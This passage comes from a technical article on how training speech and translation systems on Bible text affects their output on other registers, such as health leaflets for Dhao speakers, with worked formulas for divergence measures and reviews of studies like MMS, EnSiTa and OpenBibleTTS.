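where T is the number of slices and the sum runs over every sequence π that reduces to y. A 12-second verse has about 600 slices. No factor depends on the letters already written, so a bad start doesn't drag the rest of the transcript with it. The network does process the whole recording, however, so it can still learn which sounds and letters tend to occur together.

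An unfamiliar word usually comes out misspelled rather than replaced by something unrelated. When Keren and colleagues left German out of training, a recogniser of this type wrote "vas comt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), which a German reader could still guess.

Bayes' rule shows when the training text can still win. Suppose "table" is 50 times as common as "tablet" in the training text, and a clear recording of "tablet" favours the right word by 1,000 to 1. Then

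table : tablet = (50 : 1) × (1 : 1,000) = 1 : 20,

and the recogniser writes "tablet". If noise reduces the evidence from the audio to 10 to 1, the odds become 5 to 1 for "table". When two words sound the same, the audio does not help at all. A recogniser trained on English scripture might well write that a clinic has twenty "patience".

Developers can also bring the habits of a text back in by adding a separate language model. The software then looks for the transcript with the highest

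log p(y | x) + λ · log q(y),

where q(y) is the language model's probability for the transcript and λ sets its weight. For some tests, the MMS team trained these language models on web text. In Dhao, the obvious training text would be scripture, and a large λ would then pull the transcript of a conversation towards the wording of verses.

Some newer recognisers learn character sequences by design, because they predict each character from the audio and the characters before it. Keren and colleagues built both this type and an older type that lacks this feature. The newer type had a lower error rate on Bible recordings in languages from the training data (2.9% against 4.2%), but a higher one on languages left out of training (31.0% against 26.3%). The result fits the idea that learned sequences help on familiar material and hurt elsewhere, although it involves new languages rather than new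 registers.

### The test for religious language

The MMS team tested whether its recognisers produced too much religious language. It compared recognisers trained on Bible readings with others trained on FLEURS by having both transcribe FLEURS recordings held out of training, in 51 languages.

The team could not find speakers of most of these languages, so it compiled the word lists automatically. It listed each word whose share of the Bible transcripts was at least twice its share of Common Crawl, the public web archive. It then measured what proportion of each recogniser's output consisted of listed words. On average, that proportion was 0.7 percentage points higher for the Bible-trained recognisers, which the team called a slight bias.

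Native speakers looked at the languages with the largest differences. Most of the listed Mongolian words were ordinary vocabulary. In Persian, only two of the listed words were religious, "Jesus" and "spirit" (or "ghost"). The Bible-trained recogniser wrote them four times in the whole test, and the other recogniser never wrote them. In English, the list contained "you", "that" and "they". The two recognisers wrote "Jesus" equally often, and neither wrote "Christ" or "Lord".

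These checks make it unlikely that the recognisers often insert religious names into clear recordings of Wikipedia text, but they don't rule out a wider effect of register. The Persian recogniser trained on the Bible also wrote the word for "hand" 15 times as often as the other one. "Hand" is common in scripture, though not a religious word, so writing it in place of another word would still be a register error.

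The lists may also omit religious words, because the web text used for comparison may be largely religious. If "Lord" makes up 1% of the Bible transcripts and 0.6% of the web text, it fails the two-to-one rule. This problem should be worst in small languages, whose web text is often mostly scripture. Dhao could not have been in the test, since the method needs both FLEURS recordings and general web text.

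The test is also limited because it counts the words a recogniser writes too often but not the ones it fails to write. If the recogniser turns "refrigerator" into a string of misspelled syllables, the count of religious words doesn't change. A more sensitive test would align each transcript with the correct one and list what the recogniser wrote for each word it got wrong. It would also include noisy conversation, where the audio constrains the output less than in FLEURS.

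Most of the readers were male, so the team separately checked whether its recognisers were worse for women. Across 27 languages, the average error rates for men and women were very similar. The error rate was higher for men in 14 languages and for women in 13.

### More varied recordings

Keren and colleagues measured how much a speech recogniser gains from training data other than Bible readings. They trained one recogniser on Bible readings alone, one on several collections together, and others on the same mixture without the collection used for testing. The table gives the character error rates.

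| Test recordings | Bible readings only | Mixture without the tested collection | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 6.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| FLEURS | 35.7% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Common Voice | 43.4% | 33.5% | 19.6% |

On FLEURS, the recogniser trained only on Bible readings scored 23.8 points worse than the one trained on the full mixture. Adding other collections, but no FLEURS recordings, closed 14.8 points (62%) of that gap. On Common Voice, adding collections other than Common Voice closed 42% of the gap.

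The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from the new text or the new audio. The other collections added secular text, but also more voices, microphones and background noise, and Keren and colleagues attribute the gain to the varied audio. The 35.7% is not comparable with the 12.2% in the MMS test, because the earlier recognisers each handled one language, whereas this one handled all the languages and could write a sentence in the wrong script.

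Giving the Bible recordings more weight in training reduced errors on Bible readings but increased them on other speech tests. When Keren and colleagues gave every collection and every language equal weight, the error rate on Bible readings was 4.5%, compared with 6.1% under the weighting they finally chose. The error rate on Common Voice was higher with equal weights, and on telephone conversations it was 27.6% instead of 25.4%, so choosing the weights by the Bible score would have produced a worse recogniser for conversation.

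The difference between reading and speaking freely may matter more than the difference between scripture and Wikipedia. Keren and colleagues recorded people answering questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. In 13 languages that the training data already covered, adding this spontaneous speech to the training data cut the error rate on such speech from 39.5% to 11.5%. The new recordings were also noisier and had more speakers than the old ones, so the improvement can't be attributed to spontaneity alone.

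### Health advice in Ghana

Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) report a test close to the clinic's needs in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR, a small multilingual recogniser, on about 90,000 Bible clips in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe, then tested it on people speaking about adolescent health. They also tested an older recogniser for each language. The table gives word error rates, which measure errors by word instead of by character and can exceed 100% if the output has many extra words.

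| Recogniser | Test recordings | Twi | Dagbani | Ewe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, original | health | 106.6% | 99.1% | 109.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR, after Bible training | health | 95.1% | 88.1% | 64.8% |
| Older recognisers | Bible | 53.6% | 74.6% | 60.8% |
| Older recognisers | health | 62.2% | 56.4% | 64.0% |

Training on Bible readings helped in all three languages, but the Twi and Dagbani transcripts remained useless. Moore and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of health recordings. That is plausible, but they did not train a recogniser on health speech for comparison or report the fine-tuned model's word error rate on Bible audio. The model's high error rates could also come from its small size or the recording conditions.

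Register seems less important in the results for the older recognisers. According to Moore and colleagues, these also take their vocabulary and sound from Bible recordings, yet their error rates rose by only 8.6 points in Twi and 3.2 in Ewe, and fell in Dagbani. However, each score is based on only 50 clips, and the recognisers already got more than half the words wrong on the Bible. The Qwen3-ASR scores come from a separate set of health recordings, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

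The same study shows that audio constrains a model's output only if the model can interpret the sounds. Gemma 3n, a general language model that accepts recordings, had a word error rate of 337% on Twi Bible readings. Moore and colleagues describe its output as text unrelated to the recording, the speech equivalent of hallucination in translation.

The register of scripture can also cause errors in recognisers trained on other kinds of speech. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025) reports a word error rate of about 37% on Bible recordings for a recogniser fine-tuned on them, and between 47% and 95% for five others. Archaic terms and biblical names were frequent sources of error.

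### Reading other texts aloud

Speech synthesis reads aloud text that the user supplies, so a synthetic voice trained on scripture is unlikely to insert "Satan" into a leaflet. But it may mispronounce modern words such as "refrigerator" or read a dosage with the intonation of a scripture reading.

The MMS team tested its synthetic voices in 61 languages by using a speech recogniser to transcribe their output and comparing the transcripts with the original text. The character error rate was 11.1% for Bible text and 11.3% for Wikipedia sentences. Listeners rated them 3.51 and 3.52 out of 5, respectively. Most listeners did not have to know the language, though, so they could judge the sound but not always the pronunciation.

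For *OpenBibleTTS*, Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) built a collection of Bible recordings in 37 languages and trained three kinds of synthesis system on it from scratch, one language at a time. They compared these with two pre-trained systems, OmniVoice and Google's Gemini-TTS. In ten of the languages, three native speakers rated each system on 20 sentences from the Bible, 20 from Wikipedia and 20 from conversational text, scoring each sentence from 1 to 5.

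EveryVoice, the best of the systems trained from scratch, got the highest ratings on Bible text, but its ratings fell on the other two kinds of text. Gemini-TTS held up better across the ten languages as a whole. But in the four languages that Guzmán and colleagues class as low-resource (Hausa, Yoruba, Shona and Oromo), EveryVoice did better than the other systems on non-Bible text.

This result probably reflects the weakness of the competing systems more than the value of scripture as training data. When Gemini-TTS read Bible text aloud, a speech recogniser got 4% of the words wrong in the African languages Gemini-TTS officially supports and 41% in those it doesn't. A voice trained on 75 to 100 hours of Bible readings in the right language can beat a system that has barely learned that language, even on unfamiliar text.

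Twenty sentences are few. If ratings vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin for an average of 20 is

1.96 × 1 / √20 ≈ 0.44 points.

Pooling four languages gives 80 sentences and a margin of about 0.22. That is enough to detect a difference of half a point between two systems, but the calculation doesn't account for differences between raters and languages. With three raters per language, one person's taste can shift an average noticeably, and adding more sentences wouldn't correct that.

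EveryVoice averaged 3.49 across the four languages and all three kinds of text, and Gemini-TTS averaged 2.98. Most of this lead comes from Oromo, where EveryVoice scored 4.18 and Gemini-TTS 2.50. Without Oromo, the lead shrinks from 0.51 to 0.12 points, and Gemini-TTS scored higher in Hausa. The ratings are good evidence that a Bible-trained voice can work well in Oromo, but weak evidence about low-resource languages in general.

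## Predicting the loss before a system is built

All the losses described so far come from systems that had already been trained and tested. The clinic would like an estimate before it pays for translators or computing time. It has its leaflets in English, and the developer has the New Testament in English and Dhao, so they can compare the English texts without translating anything. Researchers have measured such differences between texts and tested how well the measurements predict translation scores.

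### Measuring the distance between two texts

The out-of-vocabulary rate is the easiest measure to compute. If the leaflets contain N words in total, and V is the set of words that occur in the training text,

OOV rate = (number of the N words that are not in V) / N.

If 60 of the 400 words in a leaflet occur in no verse, its out-of-vocabulary rate is 15%. The rate depends only on whether a word is missing, so "tablets" counts as known even though scripture never uses it for pills. The rate also falls as the training corpus grows, even if the added text is more scripture. It can also rank texts wrongly, as it did with the software text and the Qur'an in Müller and colleagues' experiment.

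Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes account of how often each word occurs. Let P(w) be the share of the word w in the leaflets and Q(w) its share in scripture. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)],

where the sum runs over all words. The result, in bits, is the average extra length per word when someone compresses the leaflets with a code designed for scripture. It becomes infinite if even one leaflet word never occurs in scripture, because Q(w) is then zero. Developers can avoid this by giving every unseen word a small share, but then the result depends on how small. The divergence from P to Q also differs from the divergence from Q to P.

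Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) solves both problems by comparing each text with the average of the two, M = ½P + ½Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Suppose a language has only three words, with shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in one text and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) in the other. The average is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), so

KL(P‖M) = 0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.35) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.35) ≈ 0.467 + 0 − 0.181 = 0.286.

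KL(Q‖M) has the same value because the two texts mirror each other, so the JSD is about 0.286 bits. The JSD ranges from 0 for texts with identical word shares to 1 for texts with no words in common. Some software uses natural logarithms, which give 0.198 for the same example and a maximum of 0.693.

JSD does not measure word order, sentence length or meaning, and single words barely change it. A word that makes up a share p of the leaflets and never occurs in scripture adds p/2 bits. If "refrigerator" makes up one in 500 leaflet words, it adds only 0.001 bits, although mistranslating it could lead someone to store the medicine wrongly and spoil it.

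A developer can also train a classifier, a program that decides whether a sentence comes from scripture or from a leaflet, and test it on equal numbers of new sentences from each. If the texts were indistinguishable, its error rate ε would be one half. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues laid the basis for turning this error into a distance,

d = 2(1 − 2ε),

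which runs from 0 to 2. An error rate of 5% gives 1.8. Unlike the word-based measures, a classifier can use word order and sentence length. But it can also use differences that don't matter for translation, such as leftover verse numbers. And since most registers are easy to tell apart, the distance from scripture may be close to 2 for leaflets and for novels alike.

All four measures compare only the inputs, so they can detect covariate shift but not concept shift. If "tablets" were equally common in both texts, it would add nothing to the JSD, even if it had to be translated differently in each.

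*Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures of how much two domains differ, using 130 combinations of training and test domain. Measures based on a neural network's representation of words in context best predicted how much a model's performance would drop, but those based on word counts were still reliable. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The paper did not test translation, although later work on translation cites it as a reason to use Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

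### A ceiling on the error

Theory also connects distance with loss. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how many errors a classifier can make in a new domain. Write e_S(h) for the share of inputs from the training domain S that a model h gets wrong, and e_T(h) for its share of errors in the new domain T. Then

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

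The model h* is the single model whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum, and λ is that sum. Any two models of the kind under consideration disagree at some rate in S and at some rate in T. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models.

The proof takes three steps. If h gets an input wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two models disagree, so

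e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h*) + (disagreement of h and h* in T).

By the definition of d, h and h* disagree at most ½ d more often in T than in S. In S they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens on at most a fraction e_S(h) + e_S(h*) of the inputs. Adding these terms to e_T(h*) gives the bound, with λ = e_S(h*) + e_T(h*).

Suppose a program sorts messages to the clinic into urgent and not urgent. It misclassifies 4% of text like its training data, half the divergence is 15%, and λ is 6%. Then it misclassifies at most 25% of the new messages. The actual error rate could be 5%, or even zero, because the divergence is a worst case over all pairs of models, and the program in use may have learned nothing that depends on the difference between the domains.

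The theorem's ceiling is probably too high to be useful for scripture and leaflets. Developers can estimate the divergence, d, with a classifier of a suitable type, using the formula above. If the classifier separates verses from leaflets with a 5% error rate, half the divergence is 90%, so the theorem rules out almost no error rates.

A low divergence doesn't guarantee a good result either, because λ may be large. If the only input is the word "tablets" and the choice is between stone and pills, no single model can be right in both domains, a problem called concept shift. A developer can't calculate λ without correct answers from the new domain. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't convert a distance between texts into a BLEU score. To predict translation quality, researchers have to fit a formula to the scores of existing systems.

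### Corpus size, distance and language as predictors

In *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict translation scores from three things a developer can know in advance: the size of the training corpus, its distance from the test text, and the similarity between the source and target languages. They used results from an earlier study that had fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual model pre-trained to restore damaged text, to translate from English into Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Sinhala and Tamil.

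For each language, some translation systems were trained on the Bible and others on news from the Indian Prime Minister's website or, for Sinhala and Tamil, on Sri Lankan government documents. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 sentence pairs. The systems were scored in spBLEU on unseen text from both corpora and on FLORES, a set of Wikipedia sentences with human translations.

Khiu and colleagues measured distance by JSD, after replacing times and numbers with placeholders and removing stopwords (very common words such as "the"). English stopword lists usually also include "not", "before" and "after", which are important in instructions for taking medicine. They measured language similarity with six published measures of distance from English, covering geography, ancestry, grammar and sounds.

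They then fitted simple curves to nine tenths of the scores and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every score. The table gives the root mean squared error of the best curve for each set of predictors.

| Predictors | Typical error in spBLEU points |
|---|---|
| Corpus size | 13.2 |
| JSD | 5.4 |
| Corpus size and JSD | 4.5 |
| Corpus size, JSD and language similarity | 4.2 |
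| Corpus size, with a separate curve for each pairing of training and test corpus | 2.3 |

JSD was by far the most useful of the three. Its correlation with the scores was −0.92, compared with 0.25 for corpus size, and the correlations for the language measures were all much weaker than both. Khiu and colleagues also used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. JSD accounted for 88% of its predictive power and size for 8%. In the linear formula with all the predictors, each additional 0.1 of JSD lowered the predicted score by about 7 points.

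Language similarity was of little use as a predictor, probably because all five languages are South Asian and roughly equally far from English on most of the measures. Size looks like a weak predictor partly because it matters mainly when the training and test domains match. In Kannada, going from 1,000 to 25,000 pairs of news raised the score on news from 12.0 to 34.3, but the same increase in Bible text raised it only from 0.3 to 1.0.

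The individual scores show where the strong correlation comes from. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Parallel Data on Multilingual Language Models for Low-resource Language Translation* (Ranathunga, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) lists the average JSD between the same corpora. The next table puts these distances beside the scores that Khiu and colleagues give for systems trained on 25,000 pairs, with the range across languages.

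| Training text | Test text | JSD | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Government | 0.10 | 38.2–47.0 |
| Bible | Bible | 0.10 | 28.1–38.5 |
| News | News | 0.15 | 34.3–37.9 |
| News | Wikipedia (FLORES) | 0.33 | 14.2–19.9 |
| Government | Wikipedia (FLORES) | 0.40 | 9.0–11.3 |
| Bible | Wikipedia (FLORES) | 0.47 | 1.9–4.2 |
| News | Bible | 0.52 | 1.7–4.8 |
| Bible | News | 0.53 | 1.0–2.9 |
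| Bible | Government | 0.56 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Government | Bible | 0.58 | 1.2–1.3 |

The scores fall almost steadily as the distance grows, but there is a wide gap between 0.15 and 0.33, and the in-domain tests are all on one side of it. A developer can tell in-domain from cross-domain tests without computing anything. Across all 99 scores that Khiu and colleagues print, the simple question of whether training and test text come from the same corpus already gives a correlation of 0.86. Using the average distances in the table instead gives −0.89. (This differs slightly from the published −0.92, whose significance levels imply about 174 scores, so the team probably included runs it did not print.)

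Among the 66 cross-domain scores alone, the correlation is still about −0.8, so JSD adds information. But for the 48 scores that pair scripture with other text, it drops to about −0.4. All 48 are below 5, so there is little variation to predict. JSD correctly predicts that a Bible-trained system of this kind will fail on other text, but it hardly distinguishes one kind of failure from another.

The typical error of 5.4 points supports the same conclusion, because the cross-domain scores average only 4.2. Khiu and colleagues note that a large distance reliably indicated a low score, but scores varied widely when the distance was small. Their cross-validation was also easier than a real forecast. When the formula predicted the score of a Kannada system trained on 10,000 verses, it could usually learn from the scores of those trained on 1,000 and 25,000. A fairer test of a forecast for Dhao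 would leave out an entire language or domain and then predict its scores.

Fitting a separate curve for each pair of corpora gave the smallest error in the first table, 2.3 points. The developer must first test a few systems on the new kind of text, but the method needs no measure of distance.

### When a model learns from more than one corpus

The distance between a training corpus and a test set is harder to interpret when the model was trained on several corpora. Ranathunga and colleagues fine-tuned mBART in four ways: on one corpus, on a mixture of corpora, on one corpus after another, and on a mixture followed by a single corpus. For each method, they calculated R², the share of the variation in scores associated with JSD, using only tests outside the training domains.

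| Fine-tuning | Average R² |
|---|---|
| One corpus | 0.78 |
| Mixture | 0.59 |
| One corpus, then another | 0.57 |
| Mixture, then one corpus | 0.20 |

The drop is partly because the team measured distance using only the last training corpus, so the measure couldn't account for earlier training. When the last corpus was the Bible, the JSD to FLORES was 0.47 regardless of what the model had trained on before. But with 25,000 pairs from each corpus, the average score was 2.8 after training on Bible text alone, 4.1 if the model had first trained on news or government text, and 12.6 if it had first trained on a mixture of both.

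The same problem arises with pre-training, because developers rarely know exactly what text a model was pre-trained on. If NLLB has learned from health information in English and Indonesian, the JSD between the Dhao New Testament and the leaflets overstates how new the leaflets are to the model. Including all the pre-training text would make the distance more accurate, but developers usually can't do this.

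After fine-tuning on 1,000 sentence pairs, NLLB scored 12.5 on FLORES when the pairs came from news or government text and 10.2 when they came from the Bible. mBART scored 4.4 and 1.3 after the same training. NLLB, the better-prepared model, scored higher in both cases and lost a much smaller share of its score when the pairs came from the Bible.

### Nine training domains in Sinhala and Tamil

The most detailed test of distance as a predictor uses *EnSiTa* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a collection of parallel text in English, Sinhala and Tamil. Over three years, more than 110 translators corrected machine-made or web-mined translations for training and translated the test sets from scratch. The training data covers nine domains: health, news, Wikipedia history, literature, mathematics, film subtitles, general web text, and existing Bible and government text. The 11 test sets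 include FLORES+ (a newer version of FLORES) and a set of prompts that people have used to get around language models' safety rules.

The team trained three kinds of model on amounts from 1,000 to 25,000 sentence pairs, or as many as the domain had. The first was a Transformer trained from scratch. The second was a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, which had already been trained to translate. The third was Gemma 3 1B, a small general language model from Google that had been trained on a wide range of text but could barely translate into these languages. Before fine-tuning, NLLB averaged 47.0 chrF++ and Gemma averaged 8.0.

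To calculate JSD, the team used only the English side of the training text. The distances between domains range from about 0.12 to 0.40, which is narrower than in the mBART study, probably because the units differ. When the team compared English with Sinhala or Tamil text, which shares almost no words with it, most of the distances were 0.68. This is close to the maximum of 0.693 for natural logarithms, whereas the maximum in bits is 1. Converted to bits, the range between domains is about 0.17 to 0.58. Pairs of Bible and government text are among the most distant, at 0.49 to 0.58, which agrees with the 0.56 and 0.58 in the mBART study. Distances from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base.

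For the Transformer trained from scratch, the correlation between Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and the cross-domain score was −0.56, so JSD explains about 31% of the variation in scores. That is too little to support the conclusion by Ranathunga and colleagues that divergence "reliably predicts" the loss for models trained from scratch. They report that divergence mattered much less for the two pre-trained models but give no correlations for them.

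This seems to conflict with the R² of 0.78 for mBART, which is also pre-trained. One likely reason for the difference is that mBART had only learned to restore text, so it still had to learn translation from the fine-tuning data. The older study also had only a few corpora, with scripture far away from all the others. Such extreme cases produce a correlation more easily than nine domains with many intermediate distances.

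For every model, training on either the Bible or literature gave the lowest average score on the other domains. Wikipedia gave the highest average for the Transformer (28.1) and Gemma (33.8). Health text gave the highest for NLLB (50.4), although health was one of the most distant domains and had only 1,000 training pairs for Sinhala and 2,000 for Tamil. NLLB averaged 40.0 after training on the Bible, apparently worse than before any fine-tuning.

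The literature corpus also fits poorly with the theory that distance decides the outcome. By JSD, it was close to both general web text and the Bible, yet it was among the worst training texts. However, it had only 6,674 Sinhala pairs, and its English sentences averaged only 11.7 words, so the shortage of text may have mattered more than its register.

### How Bible text eroded a working translator

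The low score after Bible training reflects forgetting: NLLB's translations of other text became worse as the team fine-tuned it on more scripture. The table shows how its FLORES+ score changed between fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs and fine-tuning on the largest training set for each domain.

| Fine-tuning text | Change in chrF++ on FLORES+ |
|---|---|
| Bible | −7.2 |
| Government | −2.1 |
| News | +0.1 |
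| Film subtitles | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia | +0.2 |
| General web text | +0.8 |

On the prompts for getting around safety rules, additional Bible text lowered the score by 9.2 points and government text lowered it by 2.3. By contrast, more text from any domain, including the Bible, raised Gemma 3 1B's FLORES+ score by 2.5 to 22.5 points. Ranathunga and colleagues explain that a model that is still learning to translate benefits from any parallel text, whereas one that already translates well can get worse.

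The explanation is plausible, but the models also differed in how the team trained them. The team fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA tends to limit forgetting, and the paper describes using it only for the Gemma models. TranslateGemma, a version of Gemma already trained for translation, provides better evidence. Even with a light form of LoRA, its 4-billion-parameter model lost about 3 points on FLORES+, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost none, so a larger model seems to resist forgetting better.

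Across eight domains, forgetting in NLLB had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the average distance to the other domains, meaning that the score tended to fall more when the training text was more distant. With only eight domains, chance would produce a rank correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time even if distance had no effect. The Bible also contributes a lot to the apparent trend, because its loss is more than three times the next largest in the table.

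Sentence length might also explain some of the forgetting. Bible sentences in the collection average 25.2 English words and subtitles 7.7, so 25,000 pairs contain about 630,000 words of scripture but only 193,000 of subtitles. Government sentences are also long, so the two domains that caused the most forgetting also gave the model more words to learn from. Fine-tuning NLLB on equal numbers of words from each domain could separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its distance.

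Comparing training texts of unequal size also distorts their ranking. For Sinhala, the health text had about 26,000 English words, one twenty-fourth as many as the Bible. If training NLLB on 1,000 verses instead of 25,000 raised its average on the other domains by the same 7.2 points as on FLORES+, it would score about 47, close to its original level. Health text would then lead by about 3 points instead of 10. On this estimate, most of the Bible's disadvantage comes from the amount of it used in training. A developer who fine-tunes a capable model on scripture should therefore save copies during training, since an early copy may be the best for leaflets.

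### What English word counts leave out

A distance computed on English text is the same for every target language, but the scores are not. In the EnSiTa experiments, average in-domain scores were 42.7 for translation into English, 37.9 into Tamil and 31.3 into Sinhala. Different training sentences can't explain the difference between Tamil and Sinhala. When the team trained models on the same Sinhala–Tamil pairs in both directions, translation into Tamil scored higher in 17 of 19 comparisons, by up to 15.9 points. (chrF++ scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, but the team also found that unusable output was concentrated in Sinhala. All 73 of the Gemma 3 1B models that failed in this way were translating into it.)

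English word counts can also hide differences in how a domain's terms are translated. Ranathunga and colleagues found that the English word "damned" needed three or four words in the Sinhala Bible, and the phrase varied from place to place. But many government terms have a fixed Sinhala equivalent because people coined or borrowed one under colonial rule. A system can learn a fixed term from a few examples but needs many more to learn a phrase that varies.

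*The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the two sides of a language pair may cover different subjects, because speakers of different languages tend to write about different things. It finds the mismatch stronger between distant languages, which often have little text. For the clinic, this matters more when translating from Dhao than from English. Its leaflets are first written in English, so their vocabulary is a fair guide to what the system must translate, but messages from Dhao patients would mention local foods, places and remedies that no English sample contains.

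A raw score also depends on how hard the test is. *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reports that systems trained on general web text often scored higher on government documents or JW300 than on FLORES's general sentences, even though the specialised tests might seem further from the training data. A distance measure should therefore predict the loss relative to a system trained on the test domain, s(B→B) − s(A→B), rather than the raw score.

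*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) supports this. It found that divergence between domains better predicted how far a model fell short of one trained on the new domain, while the model's drop from its own in-domain score depended more on whether the new domain was harder. Divergence also predicted losses better in tasks where the losses were severe. Neither Khiu and colleagues nor the EnSiTa team separated these two losses in their correlations, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the variation that distance did not explain.

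### The same distance with different losses

The loss depends on how a model is trained as well as on the distance between its corpora, so distance alone can't predict it. *Domain Mismatch Doesn't Always Prevent Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Edmiston, Keung and Smith, 2022) shows this for systems that learn to translate without parallel text. Earlier researchers had found that such systems work badly when the text in one language comes from Wikipedia and the text in the other from the United Nations. Edmiston and colleagues kept the same corpora but first pre-trained the model on both together, which recovered a large part of the loss in translation and in two tasks on matching words across languages.

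The loss also depends on the task. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) pre-trained one model on Wikipedia in all its languages and another on English Wikipedia and general web text in the other languages. The mismatch lowered scores by about 2 points in parsing and in judging whether one sentence follows from another, but by more than 6 points in finding names. The paper suggests the loss was larger for names because that test mostly used Wikipedia sentences. In English and Chinese, where the test used other text, the loss was about 2 points.

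Both examples concern a mismatch between languages during training, not between training text and test text, so they don't directly contradict the results for scripture. But they show that the distance between corpora can't be used to predict the loss unless the model and task stay the same.

The kind of text developers use can still matter when the correlation after pre-training is weak. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system that looks up similar translated sentences and puts them in the prompt as examples, without fine-tuning the language model. The team prepared about 29,000 machine-translated image captions for each of three languages, Assamese, Mizo and Manipuri. Similar captions had improved the team's earlier Guaraní system the most, but that system's task was to translate captions. For the new task, the team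 left the captions out and concluded that a matching domain mattered more than the amount of text.

For Dhao, a distance is therefore most useful for choosing between texts. The developer could compare the English leaflets with the English side of the New Testament, Genesis, the grammar book's example sentences and a text that might be worth translating, such as a school health book. All the samples should have the same number of words, because small samples look further apart than large ones. The distance between two halves of the leaflets shows how much remains when the register is the same. If the school book is much closer to the leaflets than scripture is, translating it is probably the better use of a translator's time.

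The EnSiTa result for NLLB is weak evidence that a pre-trained model would make this choice unimportant for Dhao, because NLLB was pre-trained on Sinhala and Tamil but not on Dhao. Kannada, which was missing from mBART's pre-training, is a closer comparison. Trained on 25,000 Bible verses, the Kannada system scored 28.1 on unseen verses and 2.2 on Wikipedia sentences. Training on 25,000 news sentence pairs, which were closer to Wikipedia by JSD, gave a score of 14.2 on the Wikipedia sentences.

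## Testing a system outside its training register

Measuring the distance between corpora can help the developer decide what to translate, but only a test on leaflets shows how well the system handles them. Many developers test on held-out Bible text instead, because it is the only text in the language that comes with a reference translation. This takes little effort and shows whether the system has learned anything of the language. But it favours the system that best imitates scripture, so the results are of little use to the clinic.

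### What a held-out Gospel measures

Researchers usually keep one book of the Bible out of training and use it for testing. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) held out the Gospel of John for their translation models, as Meta had done for its MMS speech recognisers. The Gospels are the most widely translated books of the Bible, and the team considered John the least like the other three. Even so, about 30% of its verses closely match the meaning of verses in other books. In both John and Matthew, for instance, Jesus promises believers that they will get what they ask for.

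Suppose a system translates 80% of the overlapping verses adequately but only 30% of the others. Its overall result is then

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%.

The 30% is the better estimate of how it would translate new verses, and it is still an in-domain result.

Memorisation can raise the score further. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that language models have probably been trained on the entire Bible. When translating into English, a model may recognise a verse from a few names and nouns and write out the English wording from memory. It could therefore score well on a language it can barely read. Translation into Dhao is less vulnerable to this because far fewer copies of the Dhao text exist, although a single copy in the training data is enough to compromise the test.

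A developer can check whether a model has memorised Bible verses by altering them. For example, in the Gospel of John, a boy has five loaves and two fish. A Dhao speaker could change the Dhao verse to seven loaves and four fish, then have the model translate it into English. If the output has five loaves and two fish, the model has reproduced the original verse instead of translating the altered one.

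### Designing a test around the intended uses

The developer should start by listing what the clinic wants to translate. It might need leaflets and appointment reminders translated into Dhao, and patients' messages translated from Dhao into English. Each use needs its own test text because the three differ in register and translation direction.

A domain label such as "health" is too broad to show whether a test falls outside a system's training register. Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOUQuET* that one domain can contain several registers. On television news, a presenter reads a script, a spokesperson gives rehearsed answers and a passer-by speaks spontaneously. The health text that Ranathunga and colleagues collected for Sinhala and Tamil comes from the World Health Organization and a Sri Lankan government site, so a good score on it would be weak evidence that a system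 can handle a worried parent's message.

Dhao speakers should write the patients' messages themselves instead of translating English ones. They should translate the leaflets from scratch, because correcting a machine's output leaves much of its wording in the reference translation, and similar systems then score too well against it.

Translators also need a source language they know well. Alastruey and colleagues found that translation agencies working only from English delivered poorer translations, charged more and left much of the work undone. Good translators were easier to find when they could work from French, Indonesian, Swahili or Spanish. Dhao speakers will probably work best from Indonesian, provided someone has checked the Indonesian leaflet against the English one. Translators need to know who is speaking to whom, because the English "you" doesn't show whether a leaflet addresses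 one person or several.

The developer then keeps whole leaflets out of training, because sentences from the same leaflet tend to share wording, and reports a score for each register alongside the score on unseen verses. If there is no system trained on leaflets for comparison, a second human translation can help show whether the leaflets are simply harder to translate.

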